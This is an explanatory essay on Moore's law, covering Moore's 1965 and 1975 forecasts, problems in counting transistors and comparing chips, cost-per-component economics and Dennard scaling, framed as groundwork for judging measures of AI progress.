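# Why transistor count worked as the variable of Moore's law, and whether any measure of AI progress can do the same job

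## What did Moore count, and what did he predict?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor in California and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965 as a forecast for the next ten years. That version counted components of all kinds, including resistors as well as transistors, and predicted that the number would double every year. Chipmakers kept up roughly the two-year pace for decades, and computing became enormously cheaper. People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) would like a similar number for charting progress and making forecasts, and they have several candidates. Judging those candidates requires knowing what Moore counted and what he predicted.

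### Transistors, chips and yield

A transistor is a small electronic switch in which a signal at one terminal turns a current between two others on or off. Computers use transistors to calculate and store data. Most circuits also need resistors, which limit current, capacitors, which hold charge, and diodes, which let current pass in only one direction. Until about 1960, manufacturers made all these parts separately and workers wired them together by hand on a board. An integrated circuit, or chip, has the parts and their wiring on a single piece of silicon. Jean Hoerni of Fairchild made such chips practical in 1959 by building the planar transistor, which lay flat in the silicon surface. His colleague Robert Noyce then showed how to run aluminium connections over an insulating layer on top. Fairchild announced the first silicon integrated circuit, which had four transistors, in 1961, as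 the lithography specialist Chris Mack recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

Factories make many chips at once by printing copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin round slice of silicon crystal, and then cutting it into separate pieces, each called a die. The yield is the percentage of the devices on a wafer that work, and in the early days it was very low. Fairchild's wafers of 1959 had room for about 200 transistors, of which perhaps one in ten worked.

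The main technical objection to integrated circuits was that their yield would be too low, but this wrongly assumed that transistors fail independently. Critics knew that manufacturers got only 10 to 20 percent of their transistors to work, as Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40*. If each transistor had a 20 percent chance of working, independent of the others, the chance that all eight transistors on a chip worked would be 0.2 to the eighth power, or about one in 400,000, which is too low for a viable business. But a defect is a spot on the wafer, and one spot can spoil two adjacent transistors as easily as one. According to Mack, a chip with eight transistors turned out to have about the same yield as eight transistors made singly.

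### The forecast of 1965

For its 35th anniversary, the trade magazine *Electronics* asked Moore to predict the next ten years of the semiconductor business. Integrated circuits then cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts, and the military was their main customer. Moore wanted to persuade readers that integration would become the cheaper way to make electronics, and he chose his variable to suit that argument. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), the quantity that doubles every year is "the complexity for minimum component costs".

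Moore counted the components (transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors) on a chip of the most economical size, the one at which each component cost least at the time. Chips with fewer components waste silicon and packaging, and chips with more fail too often. This number differs from both the average on the chips the industry sold and the most that could fit on a chip. Moore put it at 50 in 1965 and expected about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965. He forecast 65,000 for 1975.

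Counting all components, not just transistors, made sense at the time. One of the first circuits Fairchild built had four transistors and six resistors, so a transistor count would have left out more than half of its components.

Moore's evidence was a graph with five points, and his article did not name the devices behind them. More than fifty years later, Laws (2019) worked out their probable identities in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, using a sheet of Moore's notepaper that the Computer History Museum had acquired. Moore had sketched and labelled seven chips on it for a 1967 talk. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* describes each one. The last column below shows the counts if the number had doubled exactly every year from a single transistor in 1959.

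| Year | Fairchild device | Components | Exact yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Three-input logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half shift register (probable) | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Clocked flip-flop, a one-bit memory | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 64 |
| 1966 | Four-bit shift register (after the article) | 125 | 128 |
| 1967 | Gate array (after the article) | 264 | 256 |

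The 1963 entry is the doubtful one, because the chip in the photograph for the 1967 talk has 33 components, while the point on Moore's graph corresponds to 18. Laws suggests that a colleague substituted a more complex chip because the original was not available.

Moore plotted the base-two logarithm of the component count, so each doubling moves a point up by one unit and steady yearly doubling appears as a straight line with a slope of one. Extending that line from one component in 1959 gives sixteen doublings by 1975, for a total of 2^16, or 65,536, components.

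These data were thin evidence for a long-range forecast. All five devices came from one company, the first was not an integrated circuit, and the last was still in Fairchild's laboratory when Moore drew the line. The data covered a roughly sixtyfold increase, and Moore extended it by another factor of a thousand. He acknowledged some of this in the article, calling the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason to expect a change for at least ten years. The graph became famous for its accuracy, but when Gibbs (1997) asked him in *Gordon E. Moore* whether he had sincerely believed the extrapolation, Moore answered that the precision "wasn't even important for the argument". That seems fair, because his argument that integration would make electronics cheap needed only a steep rise, and a forecast of 20,000 or 200,000 would have supported it equally well.

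### The revision of 1975

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, updated his graph in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) and reported that complexity had roughly doubled every year since the first integrated circuits. The newest point was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a dense type of memory chip, that stored 16,384 bits. According to Mack, the CCD chips that Intel was then preparing had some 32,000 components, about half the predicted 65,000, which put them about a year behind a curve that doubles yearly. Measured from the single transistor of 1959, the count had doubled about every thirteen months.

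However, the 1975 graph shows the most complex chips available, while the 1965 forecast was about the most economical ones. The most economical chips couldn't have had more components than the most complex ones, so their component count can hardly have been above 32,000 in 1975 and was probably lower. The variable changed again soon afterwards. A newer kind of circuitry, metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS), largely eliminated resistors from big chips, so engineers began counting only transistors, and the law has usually referred to transistor count since.

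Mollick (2006) concludes from such changes that Moore's law is really several laws which "replaced each other in succession", and that periodic revision made it look accurate. This is hard to dispute as a point about definitions, but how much it damages the law depends on whether the gap between the definitions stays constant. If one count is always half of another, switching to the smaller count lowers the line on a base-2 logarithmic graph by one unit but doesn't change its slope, which determines the doubling time. If the gap widened over the years, the two counts would have different doubling times.

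Moore also changed the forecast itself. Chipmakers had little wasted space left to squeeze out of the layout, which had been one source of past gains, and Moore predicted that the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade. Moore allowed about five more years at the old rate because Intel had denser CCD memories on the way. But stray radiation from the packaging material could wipe out bits in those memories, Intel dropped them after a single product, and the slope changed at once. Five more years of annual doubling followed by five at the slower rate would have multiplied the count by about 180 between 1975 and 1985, compared with 32 for ten years at the slower rate. Moore later admitted that starting the new slope in 1975 would have made the prediction much more accurate.

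Many people attribute a third figure, 18 months, to Moore. In a talk to chip designers, he said, "I never said 18 months. I said one year and two years" (Moore, 2003, *Keynote Transcript*). The figure came from an Intel colleague, Dave House, whom Moore also credited in a 2005 interview with Engineer Live. House was talking about processor performance, which rises faster than component count. The figure had spread even within Intel by September 1997, when the host of the company's developer conference introduced Moore with a joke in which Moore lets a day's fishing decide the doubling time and catches 18 fish (Moore, 1997, *Keynote Transcript*).

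The 18-month figure has some basis. According to Mack, transistor counts on memory chips, which repeat one simple pattern, doubled about every 18 months, and in Moore's 2003 data processor performance doubled about every 20. But Brenner (2001), in *More on Moore's Law*, examined a published graph of transistor counts on Intel processors from the early 1970s to the late 1990s and found that they doubled every 26 months, although the caption implied 18. Small differences in doubling time compound. Over ten years, a count grows by a factor of about 1,000 if it doubles every 12 months, about 100 if every 18, 32 if every 24, and about 25 if every 26.

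### What kind of law it is

The Caltech professor Carver Mead gave Moore's law its name, which is a little misleading. Laws (2015), in *Moore's Law@50*, calls the law an observation and "not a law of nature or science". The better term is technology law, an empirical regularity in which some measured property of a technology changes at a steady rate over time or with cumulative production. Moore's law describes change over time. If N₀ is the count in a starting year and T the doubling time, the count t years later is N₀ × 2^(t/T).

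The best-known law of the second type is Wright's law, in which cost falls in proportion to x^(−w), where x is the total number of units ever made and w is a constant. While production grows exponentially at rate g, cost also falls exponentially in time, at rate w × g, so the two types are impossible to tell apart. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, note that every data set so far has been like this. The two laws will give different forecasts once growth in production slows.

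Researchers have found such regularities in dozens of technologies, though the rates differ widely. One survey, cited in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), found rates from 3.1 to 65 percent improvement a year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) applied a generalised Moore's law to the costs of 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so each year's value is the previous year's plus a constant step plus noise. When they tested the method on past data, the forecast errors for many of the technologies followed a single distribution. A forecaster can therefore predict a value and give a sound estimate of how far off it may be.

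Whether a technology follows any such law can depend on which property one measures. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of onshore wind power into the turbine and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbine cost has fallen by about 4 percent a year since 1980. The other costs have shown no long-term decline, so they expect the total to level off at around 35 dollars per megawatt-hour. An analyst who tracked only turbine cost would therefore forecast the price of electricity poorly, even though turbine cost itself follows such a law well.

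Measures of a technology can also be divided into input measures, which record what goes into it, such as money or computing power, and output measures, which record what it can do. Transistor count falls between the two, because transistors are what a chip factory produces but only an ingredient in the computer someone buys. The investor Steve Jurvetson, in *moore evermore in computer history happy 50th birthday to the law* (2015), points out that customers pay for computing speed and data storage and have no reason to care about transistors. Transistor count could stand in for speed and storage as long as more transistors brought more of both.

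Transistor count had five properties that made it usable, and together they form a test for any proposed measure of AI progress. First, a rival or a historian could check it from a photograph of the chip, without the maker's help. Second, it had a true zero, so a chip with 2,000 transistors had exactly twice as many as one with 1,000, and anyone could add up the counts of different chips. Third, engineers could control it because they knew which dimensions to shrink and which defects to remove to raise it. Fourth, it was tied to cost and performance, because shrinking transistors to fit more on a chip also made each one cheaper and, for decades, faster. Fifth, chipmakers and their suppliers could use it as a shared target for a given year.

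The discussion of AI uses four terms. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, answer questions and produce computer code. Pretraining is the first stage of building one, in which developers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. In reinforcement learning, usually a later stage, the model attempts tasks, and software adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

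## What made the number of transistors easy to agree on?

To say that a quantity has doubled, we need a scale on which doubling has a fixed meaning. The usual classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), written after a British committee had spent seven years arguing over whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness. Stevens proposed defining measurement as assigning numbers to things by a rule, and then asking how far one could change the numbers without losing information.

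### Three kinds of scale

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral but doesn't indicate how much harder it is. Replacing the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 10 and 11 would lose no information. An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, has meaningful differences but an arbitrary zero. A ratio scale has meaningful differences and a true zero, so multiples are meaningful too. Its values can be changed only by multiplying them all by the same constant, as in converting feet to inches.

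Suppose that three judges grade four chips, made in successive years, for overall quality, and that they agree completely about the order.

| Year | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8,000 |

Suppose three judges grade the quality of each year's chip, and all agree that each chip is better than the last. Judge A's grades double every year, Judge B's rise by equal steps and Judge C's level off. The judges agree about the chips, so no fact about the chips could settle whether quality is doubling. Many scores for AI systems share this weakness. Transistor counts don't, because they double every year whether they are written in ones or in thousands.

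A doubling time has no fixed meaning on an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68. Multiplying every value by a constant a leaves a doubling intact, because 2ax / ax = 2. Adding a constant b as well gives (2ax + b) / (ax + b), which equals 2 only if b is zero. Moore's graph depended on having a ratio scale because he plotted logarithms, which Stevens held to be proper only for ratio scales.

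Stevens put counting first among the ratio scales and remarked that it is so basic that discussions of measurement rarely mention it. Counts are also additive, so one can total the transistors in a phone or in a factory's yearly output. Density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, is a ratio scale but isn't additive: if two chips each have 100 million per square millimetre, the pair side by side still has 100 million. Stevens thought that physicists made too much of additivity, since one can construct a ratio scale without it, and density would indeed be enough for fitting a doubling time. But additivity lets people who disagree about what counts as one chip convert each other's figures.

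### Counting the transistors on one chip

Even a count needs a rule about what to include. Intel reported 29,000 transistors in its 8086 processor, the ancestor of the processors in most personal computers. Shirriff (2023), in *Counting the transistors in the 8086 processor*, traced every transistor in photographs of the silicon and counted 19,618. The difference comes mainly from read-only memory (ROM), the permanent storage for the processor's built-in instructions. A ROM is a grid in which a transistor at a position represents a 1 and an empty position represents a 0. Intel counted every position in the 8086's ROMs and similar grids, whether or not it held a transistor. Adding the empty positions, about 9,659 by Shirriff's count, brings the total to 29,277.

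Intel's method is defensible because empty positions take up space on the chip just as full ones do, and the total stays the same when engineers rewrite the stored instructions. Shirriff's figure also depends on choices about what to count as a transistor. More than a dozen transistors wired in parallel drive each output pin, and each group could be counted as one. Another 43 work as diodes, and 2,689 act basically as resistors.

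Intel's Sandy Bridge processor of 2011 had two official transistor counts. *Counting Transistors* (Shimpi, 2011) explained that the circuit diagram had 995 million transistors while the factory laid down 1.16 billion, because designers sometimes turn one transistor in the diagram into four on the silicon. The next model, Ivy Bridge, had 1.4 billion by the factory count, an increase of 21 percent. Comparing that figure with Sandy Bridge's diagram count would wrongly give an increase of 41 percent.

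Some published counts are mistakes. AMD told reviewers that its Bulldozer chip had 2 billion transistors, then about three months later asked them to change the figure to 1.2 billion. Shimpi (2011), in *AMD Revises Bulldozer Transistor Count*, had no explanation for the original number.

A correct count can still mislead buyers about quality. In the 1960s, makers of portable radios advertised the number of transistors inside, and a reader of Shirriff's article recalled that some makers raised the number by adding reject transistors that were not connected to the circuit. A ten-transistor radio with four of these rejects worked no better than a six-transistor radio, even though its advertised count was correct.

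These discrepancies amount to little time when the number of transistors doubles every two years. The two counts for the 8086 differ by a factor of about 1.5, or 14 months of growth. The two for Sandy Bridge differ by about five months of growth, and AMD's error equals just under 18 months.

The longer the series, the less a change of counting rule affects the doubling time. The journalist Samuel K. Moore writes in *The Node Is Nonsense* that the number of transistors on a single chip grew about 15-million-fold between 1971 and 2020. That is 23.8 doublings in 49 years, or one every 24.7 months. If a change of counting rule had inflated the last figure by half, the true doubling time would be 25.3 months. Over only four years, the same inflation would make a fourfold rise look sixfold, and a doubling time of 24 months would appear to be less than 19.

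### Which chips, in which years

Choosing which chips to plot causes bigger disagreements than choosing how to count transistors. Moore himself had switched from the most economical chip to the most complex by 1975. Tuomi, the main critic of the law's record, points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that typical chips can be far less complex than the most complex ones. When Moore plotted Intel's 1977 and 1978 chips against his line for the most complex chips, most fell below it by a factor of ten, a hundred or even a thousand.

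Switching from counting components to counting transistors did less harm, at least for memory. Each bit in a dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the usual main memory of a computer, needs one transistor and one capacitor. Intel's 16-kilobit DRAM of the mid-1970s therefore had somewhat over 16,384 transistors and about 16,384 capacitors. Later DRAMs kept the same kind of cell, so the ratio of components to transistors stayed constant and the doubling time did not change.

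Memory and processors, however, grew at different rates. Flamm (2004) reports in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* that DRAM became the industry's unofficial gauge of the law. Each new generation of DRAM typically held four times as much data as the last and arrived three years later, which is a doubling every 18 months. Flamm links the popular 18-month version of the law to this series, though Moore gave a different origin.

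But Mollick fitted a curve to 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and got a doubling time of about 26 months. Mollick was measuring transistors per square millimetre, and the chips were also getting larger. Flamm writes Moore's 1975 analysis of these factors as an equation:

components per chip = k × (area of chip / area per component)

Here k covers what Moore called cleverness, meaning better use of the space on the chip. At Mollick's rate, density rises about 2.6-fold in three years, so the chip's area would have to grow by about half for capacity to rise fourfold. Tuomi found that some writers defined Moore's law per square inch and others per chip, often without noticing the difference.

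Analysts can also disagree about a chip's date. A chip type typically sells for about a decade, and Tuomi shows that one could place the 16-kilobit DRAM in 1976, when it became available, or in 1983, when shipments peaked. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts grow by a factor of 11 over those seven years. Always using the launch date gives a sound slope, but choosing whichever date puts each chip closest to the trend line can make almost any series look regular.

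The count also depends on whether it covers a die or a package, the casing that holds one or more dies. Intel's Pentium II had its cache, a small, fast memory that supplies the processor, on separate chips in the same package. Intel put the cache on the processor die from the second generation of its cheaper Celeron line. The Celeron went from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a few months in 1998, and the added transistors were memory. Moving a cache from a neighbouring die onto the processor die raises the count per die but leaves the count per package about the same.

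The same choice arises on a larger scale with AI chips. Nvidia's A100, a 2020 processor widely used to train AI models, has about 54 billion transistors on one die. Its Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two dies of 104 billion each, which Nvidia joins in one package and sells as a single processor. The table compares the resulting doubling times with those for older chips. The figures for Intel's whole series and for Nvidia are calculated from the first and last counts.

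| Series | Period | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Intel processors (Tuomi) | First decade from 1971 | 22 |
| Intel processors after the 80386 (Tuomi) | Late 1980s to early 1990s | 33 |
| Intel Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II (Tuomi) | 1990s | 54 |
| Intel processors, 2,250 to 42 million transistors | 1971 to 2000 | 24.5 |
| DRAM, bits per chip (Flamm) | From 1970 | 18 |
| DRAM, transistors per square millimetre (Mollick) | Late 1970s to mid-1990s | 26 |
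| Nvidia, transistors per package | 2020 to 2024 | 25 |
| Nvidia, transistors per die | 2020 to 2024 | 51 |

Someone could use the Nvidia figures to argue that Moore's law is on schedule or that it is running at half speed, according to whether they count the 208 billion transistors in the package or the 104 billion on each of its two dies. Both sides would agree on these counts and disagree only about which one matters, which depends on the purpose. The package count suits a buyer who wants to know what a processor contains, and the die count suits an engineer who wants to know how much a factory can fit on one piece of silicon.

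The doubling times in the table also differ less between the long series than between the short ones. Intel's processors had stretches with doubling times of 33 and 54 months but averaged about two years from 1971 to 2000, partly because Intel moved so much memory onto them near the end. The remaining differences, such as 18 months versus 26, still matter for forecasts, but the quantities compared are in the same unit, so anyone with the list of chips can recalculate them.

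### Names in nanometres

The industry's other famous number, the one used to name generations of manufacturing technology, has worked less well than transistor count. Chipmakers call each generation a node, and since the early 1990s they have named nodes by a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Before that, Mack recounts in IEEE Spectrum, they used the capacity of the DRAM that each generation could produce.

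The length in the name originally corresponded to a measurement on the chip. Samuel K. Moore explains that in the 1970s and 1980s, the length of the transistor's gate, which controls the current, was about equal to half the distance from the start of one metal wire to the start of the next. Both shrank by about 30 percent with each generation. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, each transistor then needed about half the area, and density roughly doubled.

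In the mid-1990s manufacturers began shrinking the gate faster than everything else, so transistors of the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates. Later, gates became longer than the node names implied. Intel's 22-nanometre transistors of 2011 had 26-nanometre gates, and by the 7-nanometre node gates were 15 nanometres long, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*. Node names also stopped being comparable between companies. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* notes that Intel's "10 nm" has about the same density as TSMC and Samsung's "7 nm".

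Mark Bohr, who directed process architecture at Intel, complained about this in an essay for the company. Some chipmakers, wrote Bohr, in *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, had moved to a smaller number with little or no increase in density. Intel had an obvious interest here, as its own names made its technology look older than it was, but Bohr's proposal was one that outsiders could check. He would take two standard circuits, a NAND gate (a simple logic circuit of four transistors) and a scan flip-flop (a larger one that stores a bit), and combine their densities:

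density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors / NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors / flip-flop area)

The weights reflect the mix of very small and very large circuits in a typical design. Bohr rejected the more obvious method of dividing a chip's total count by its area, because the result depends heavily on the design, including how much cache it has. The specifications that Shimpi published alongside AMD's correction support Bohr. Intel's Sandy Bridge chips all used the same 32-nanometre technology, but their density ranges from about 3.8 million transistors per square millimetre for a small two-core version to 5.2 million for a large six-core one.

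Others have proposed replacing the node name with several numbers. Paolo Gargini, who led the industry's forecasting of future nodes, suggested giving the minimum distance between gates, the minimum distance between wires, and the number of layers of transistors. Under his scheme, a 5-nanometre node becomes G48M36T1. A group of academics and engineers preferred three densities, for logic, for memory and for the connections between them. Brian Cline of the chip designer Arm doubts that any single measure of logic density can suit every kind of chip, because processors differ so much in their mix of logic and memory. He seems to be right, and this explains why density has been harder to agree on than transistor count. Someone has to decide which circuits are typical before giving a density for a whole technology, but not before counting the transistors on a particular chip.

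### Was the law redefined to save it?

Mollick's charge that repeated revision made Moore's law look accurate is more serious than these quibbles about counting, and other critics go further. Tuomi argues that the law never accurately described the industry, and that it became popular partly because it left people so much freedom to interpret it and choose their data. One good example of his starts with Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,250 transistors in 1971. If the count had doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors in 2000 than it did, yet the 18-month version was then in wide circulation, including on Intel's own website.

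Mollick found that Moore selected the data in his 1975 graph, which has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that it was hard to find products from those years whose complexity came close to the potential limit. Leaving them out was reasonable for a graph of what factories could achieve. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, had reprinted the graph in *Science* and *Scientific American* without that context, and it looked like a history of steady growth in the whole industry. Mollick writes that the graph would look much less regular with the missing chips included.

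Friedman and Hanbicki (2021), in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics*, take the complaint further. They argue that if someone can always find a version of the law that still holds, no observation could show that the law has failed, so it isn't a proper hypothesis. They are responding partly to a defender of the law who called it "a fluid idea whose definition changes over time" and concluded that it could not end. Their argument is convincing against that defender. However, they also define and reject a specific version, in which the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling about every two years and is a good measure of computer performance. So a version with a fixed variable and a fixed rate is testable.

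Moore's forecast also held up better than the charge suggests. He announced the two-year rate in 1975, before the slowdown, although Mollick notes that he knew from inside the industry which chips were coming. One can test the forecast with a fixed definition. Intel's 8080 processor had 4,500 transistors. Doubling that every two years until 2000 gives 26 million if one dates the chip to 1975, as Tuomi does, or 37 million if one uses its release in 1974. The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. For 1997, during the slow stretch, the same calculation gives 9 million or 13 million, and that year's Pentium II had 7.5 million. In both years the forecast was within a factor of two, after growth of more than a thousandfold.

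## Why did more transistors mean cheaper and faster chips?

Rising transistor counts mattered outside the semiconductor industry because chips also became cheaper and faster, though a higher count guarantees neither. Chips became cheaper because manufacturers spread the cost of each package over more components and made every component smaller. They became faster because, until about 2005, engineers could lower a transistor's voltage in proportion to its size. Clock speeds have risen little since then, and analysts disagree about whether the newest transistors are cheaper than the ones they replace.

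### The cheapest chip to make

Suppose the silicon for one component costs s, and a package costs P whatever it contains. A chip with N components uses silicon worth s × N. Some chips come out defective, and the good ones must cover their cost. If defects land on the wafer at random, averaging d for each component's worth of area, a chip escapes all of them with probability e^(−dN), where e is about 2.718. The factory therefore has to make e^(dN) chips for every good one. Adding a package for each good chip and dividing by N gives:

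cost per component = s × e^(dN) + P / N

The package cost per component, P / N, falls as the chip gets bigger, while the silicon term rises because more chips fail. The table uses invented figures, with silicon at 1 cent per component, a package at 100 cents, and d at either 0.01 (one defect per 100 components) or 0.005.

| Components on the chip | Cents per component, d = 0.01 | Cents per component, d = 0.005 |
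|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 108 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| 300 | 20.4 | 4.8 |

At the higher defect rate, the cost per component is lowest on a chip with about 70 components, at 3.4 cents each. Halving the defect rate moves the minimum to about 108 components, at 2.6 cents each. In general, the minimum is where N² × e^(dN) equals P / (s × d).

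Moore published cost curves of this shape in 1965. He wrote that for simple circuits, cost per component is nearly inversely proportional to the number of components, which is the P / N term, but that falling yields raise it again as more components are added. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that cost per component was lowest at about ten components in 1962, compared with 50 in 1965. The formula reproduces the shape of his curves and the direction in which they moved, but the invented costs differ from Fairchild's. In 1965 packages cost far more than the silicon inside them, but in the illustration the silicon costs slightly more than the package.

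The steep right-hand side of the curve also explains why Moore treated the most economical chip and the most complex one as nearly the same. He reasoned that nobody would build far beyond the minimum cost per component, because costs rose so quickly there. In the illustration, a chip with 300 components costs six times as much per component as one at that minimum.

### What smaller components did to the cost

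Shrinking components helps more than removing defects. If each component takes half the area, it uses half the silicon and is half as likely to have a defect in it, so both s and d halve. With these values, the formula gives the lowest cost per component, 1.7 cents, for a chip with 141 components. That is exactly twice as many components at half the cost each, so the whole chip still costs about $2.42.

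But the count can rise without components getting smaller. Moore calculated in 1975 that components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1960. He attributed a factor of 32 to smaller dimensions, a factor of 20 to larger chips, and the remaining 100 or so to cleverness in using the space. A larger chip spreads the cost of its package over more components, but it doesn't make the silicon under each one cheaper. Flamm points out that a chip with ever more components could in principle be the size of a pizza, and its cost per component might rise.

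Calculating the cost of a component from the transistor count therefore requires an assumption about the cost of a square centimetre of finished silicon. Flamm assumed this cost was constant. Processing a given area of wafer became about 5.5 percent more expensive each year from 1983 to 1998, but a growing share of the area yielded good chips. About every three years, a new generation of equipment halved the area of a component. On these assumptions, the cost of a component halves every three years, a fall of 21 percent a year.

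Actual prices fell faster than that. Flamm reports that quality-adjusted prices of both memory chips and microprocessors fell by roughly 30 percent a year from 1974 to 1995, and by more than 60 percent a year in the late 1990s. He suspected that the gap came from his assumption that chips double in area with every generation.

Moore said that by 1995 a memory chip with over four million transistors sold for less than a single planar transistor had in 1960. He estimated that the cost of a transistor had fallen about ten-million-fold. In 1965 he had forecast a tenfold fall over the next five years, and a tenfold fall every five years for 35 years compounds to ten-million-fold.

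In the same speech, Moore warned about the cost of making chips. A typical piece of factory equipment cost about $12,000 when he and Noyce founded Intel in 1968, and he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. The new machines processed no more wafers per hour, though each wafer had sixteen times the area, so the equipment needed to process a given area per hour cost about sixty times as much. Transistors still became cheaper because density had risen much more than that, but they would stop getting cheaper if density gains slowed while equipment prices kept climbing.

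### Dennard's rules

Almost all modern chips use MOS transistors. Each has a gate, separated from the silicon by a thin insulating layer. When the voltage on the gate reaches a level called the threshold voltage, the transistor turns on and current can flow through a channel beneath the gate. Moore noted in 1965 that smaller dimensions would allow higher speed for the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard's group at IBM worked out the rules in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974). They divided every dimension of a transistor, including the thickness of the insulator, and all the voltages by a factor k. They also multiplied by k the concentration of impurities that engineers add to silicon to control how it conducts.

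Voltage and distance shrink together, so the electric field inside the transistor stays the same and electrons travel at the same speed over a shorter distance. The other rules follow by arithmetic. Capacitance is the charge a part stores per volt, and a circuit's delay is the charge it must move, V × C, divided by the current that moves it. The last column gives the values for a shrink of k = 1.4, about one generation.

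| Quantity | How it depends on the others | Changes by | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | Chosen by the engineer | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Voltage V | Chosen by the engineer | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Area A | Length × width | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Current I | (Width / length) × V² / insulator thickness | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Capacitance C | A / insulator thickness | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Delay | V × C / I | 1/k | 0.71 |
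| Power per circuit | V × I | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | V × I / A | 1 | 1.00 |

A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as fast, without giving off more heat. It performs 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as many switching operations per second on the same power. Manufacturers who shrank transistors to make them cheaper also made them faster, which is why Moore could say in 1995 that "by making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously".

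Dennard's group tested the rules by building transistors of two sizes, one five times smaller than the other in every dimension. When they plotted the small transistor's behaviour with the voltage and current scales divided by five, its curves nearly matched the large one's. Its threshold voltage was also five times lower. They thought the exact match in current was partly luck, because more accurate measurements on larger devices showed that electrons moved about 10 percent less freely in the more heavily treated silicon.

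They also identified two things that the rules did not improve. A thinner wire has more resistance, which cancels the benefit of its lower capacitance, so signals take as long as before to travel along it. The other was the small current that flows when a transistor is supposed to be off, which in their words "does not scale as desired".

### Why the rules stopped working

Chipmakers never followed the rules exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) traced the voltages of microprocessors over two decades. Manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, partly because they had moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that used about a tenth as much power as the type it replaced. After that they lowered the voltage roughly in proportion to transistor size, reaching about 1.3 volts at the 130-nanometre node.

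Designers also raised clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, by dividing the work into shorter steps. Clock speed roughly doubled with each generation, while faster transistors alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.4 under Dennard's rules. Even with ideal voltage scaling, this extra speed raises the heat from each unit of area by a factor of 2 / 1.4, or 43 percent, per generation. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density in microprocessors had risen thirtyfold over the period they studied.

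The limit on voltage came from the leakage that Dennard's group had described in 1974. Below the threshold voltage, the current through a transistor falls exponentially as the gate voltage falls. The rate of that fall depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor doesn't change it. Dennard's group considered cooling the chip in proportion to the shrink, which would mean running at about −64 °C instead of 20 °C after a single shrink by 1.4. They rejected this because the cold would also change how easily electrons move and upset the rule for current.

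In hot chips, lowering a transistor's threshold voltage by about a tenth of a volt multiplies its leakage by ten (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006, *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*). Shrinking a transistor with a 0.4-volt threshold by a factor of 1.4 under the original rules lowers the threshold to 0.29 volts and multiplies leakage by about 14, and a chip of the same size then has twice as many transistors. When transistors were larger and thresholds higher, leakage was so small that a fourteenfold rise made no difference.

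Engineers could lower only the supply voltage, but this makes transistors slower, because their speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage. By the 90-nanometre generation, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts, lowering both voltages further would have raised the total power needed for the same performance. Horowitz and colleagues add that designers of fast chips deliberately let leakage power grow to around 30 percent of switching power, because that compromise uses the least power overall.

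If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking transistors by a factor of k reduces the energy of each switching operation only by a factor of k, compared with k³ under Dennard's rules. A chip of the same size with k² times as many transistors, each running k times as fast, then produces k² times as much heat per unit of area. Because k is about 1.4 per generation, the heat doubles every generation, and Dennard and his colleagues projected a fourfold rise over two generations. Even at an unchanged clock speed, the heat rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation.

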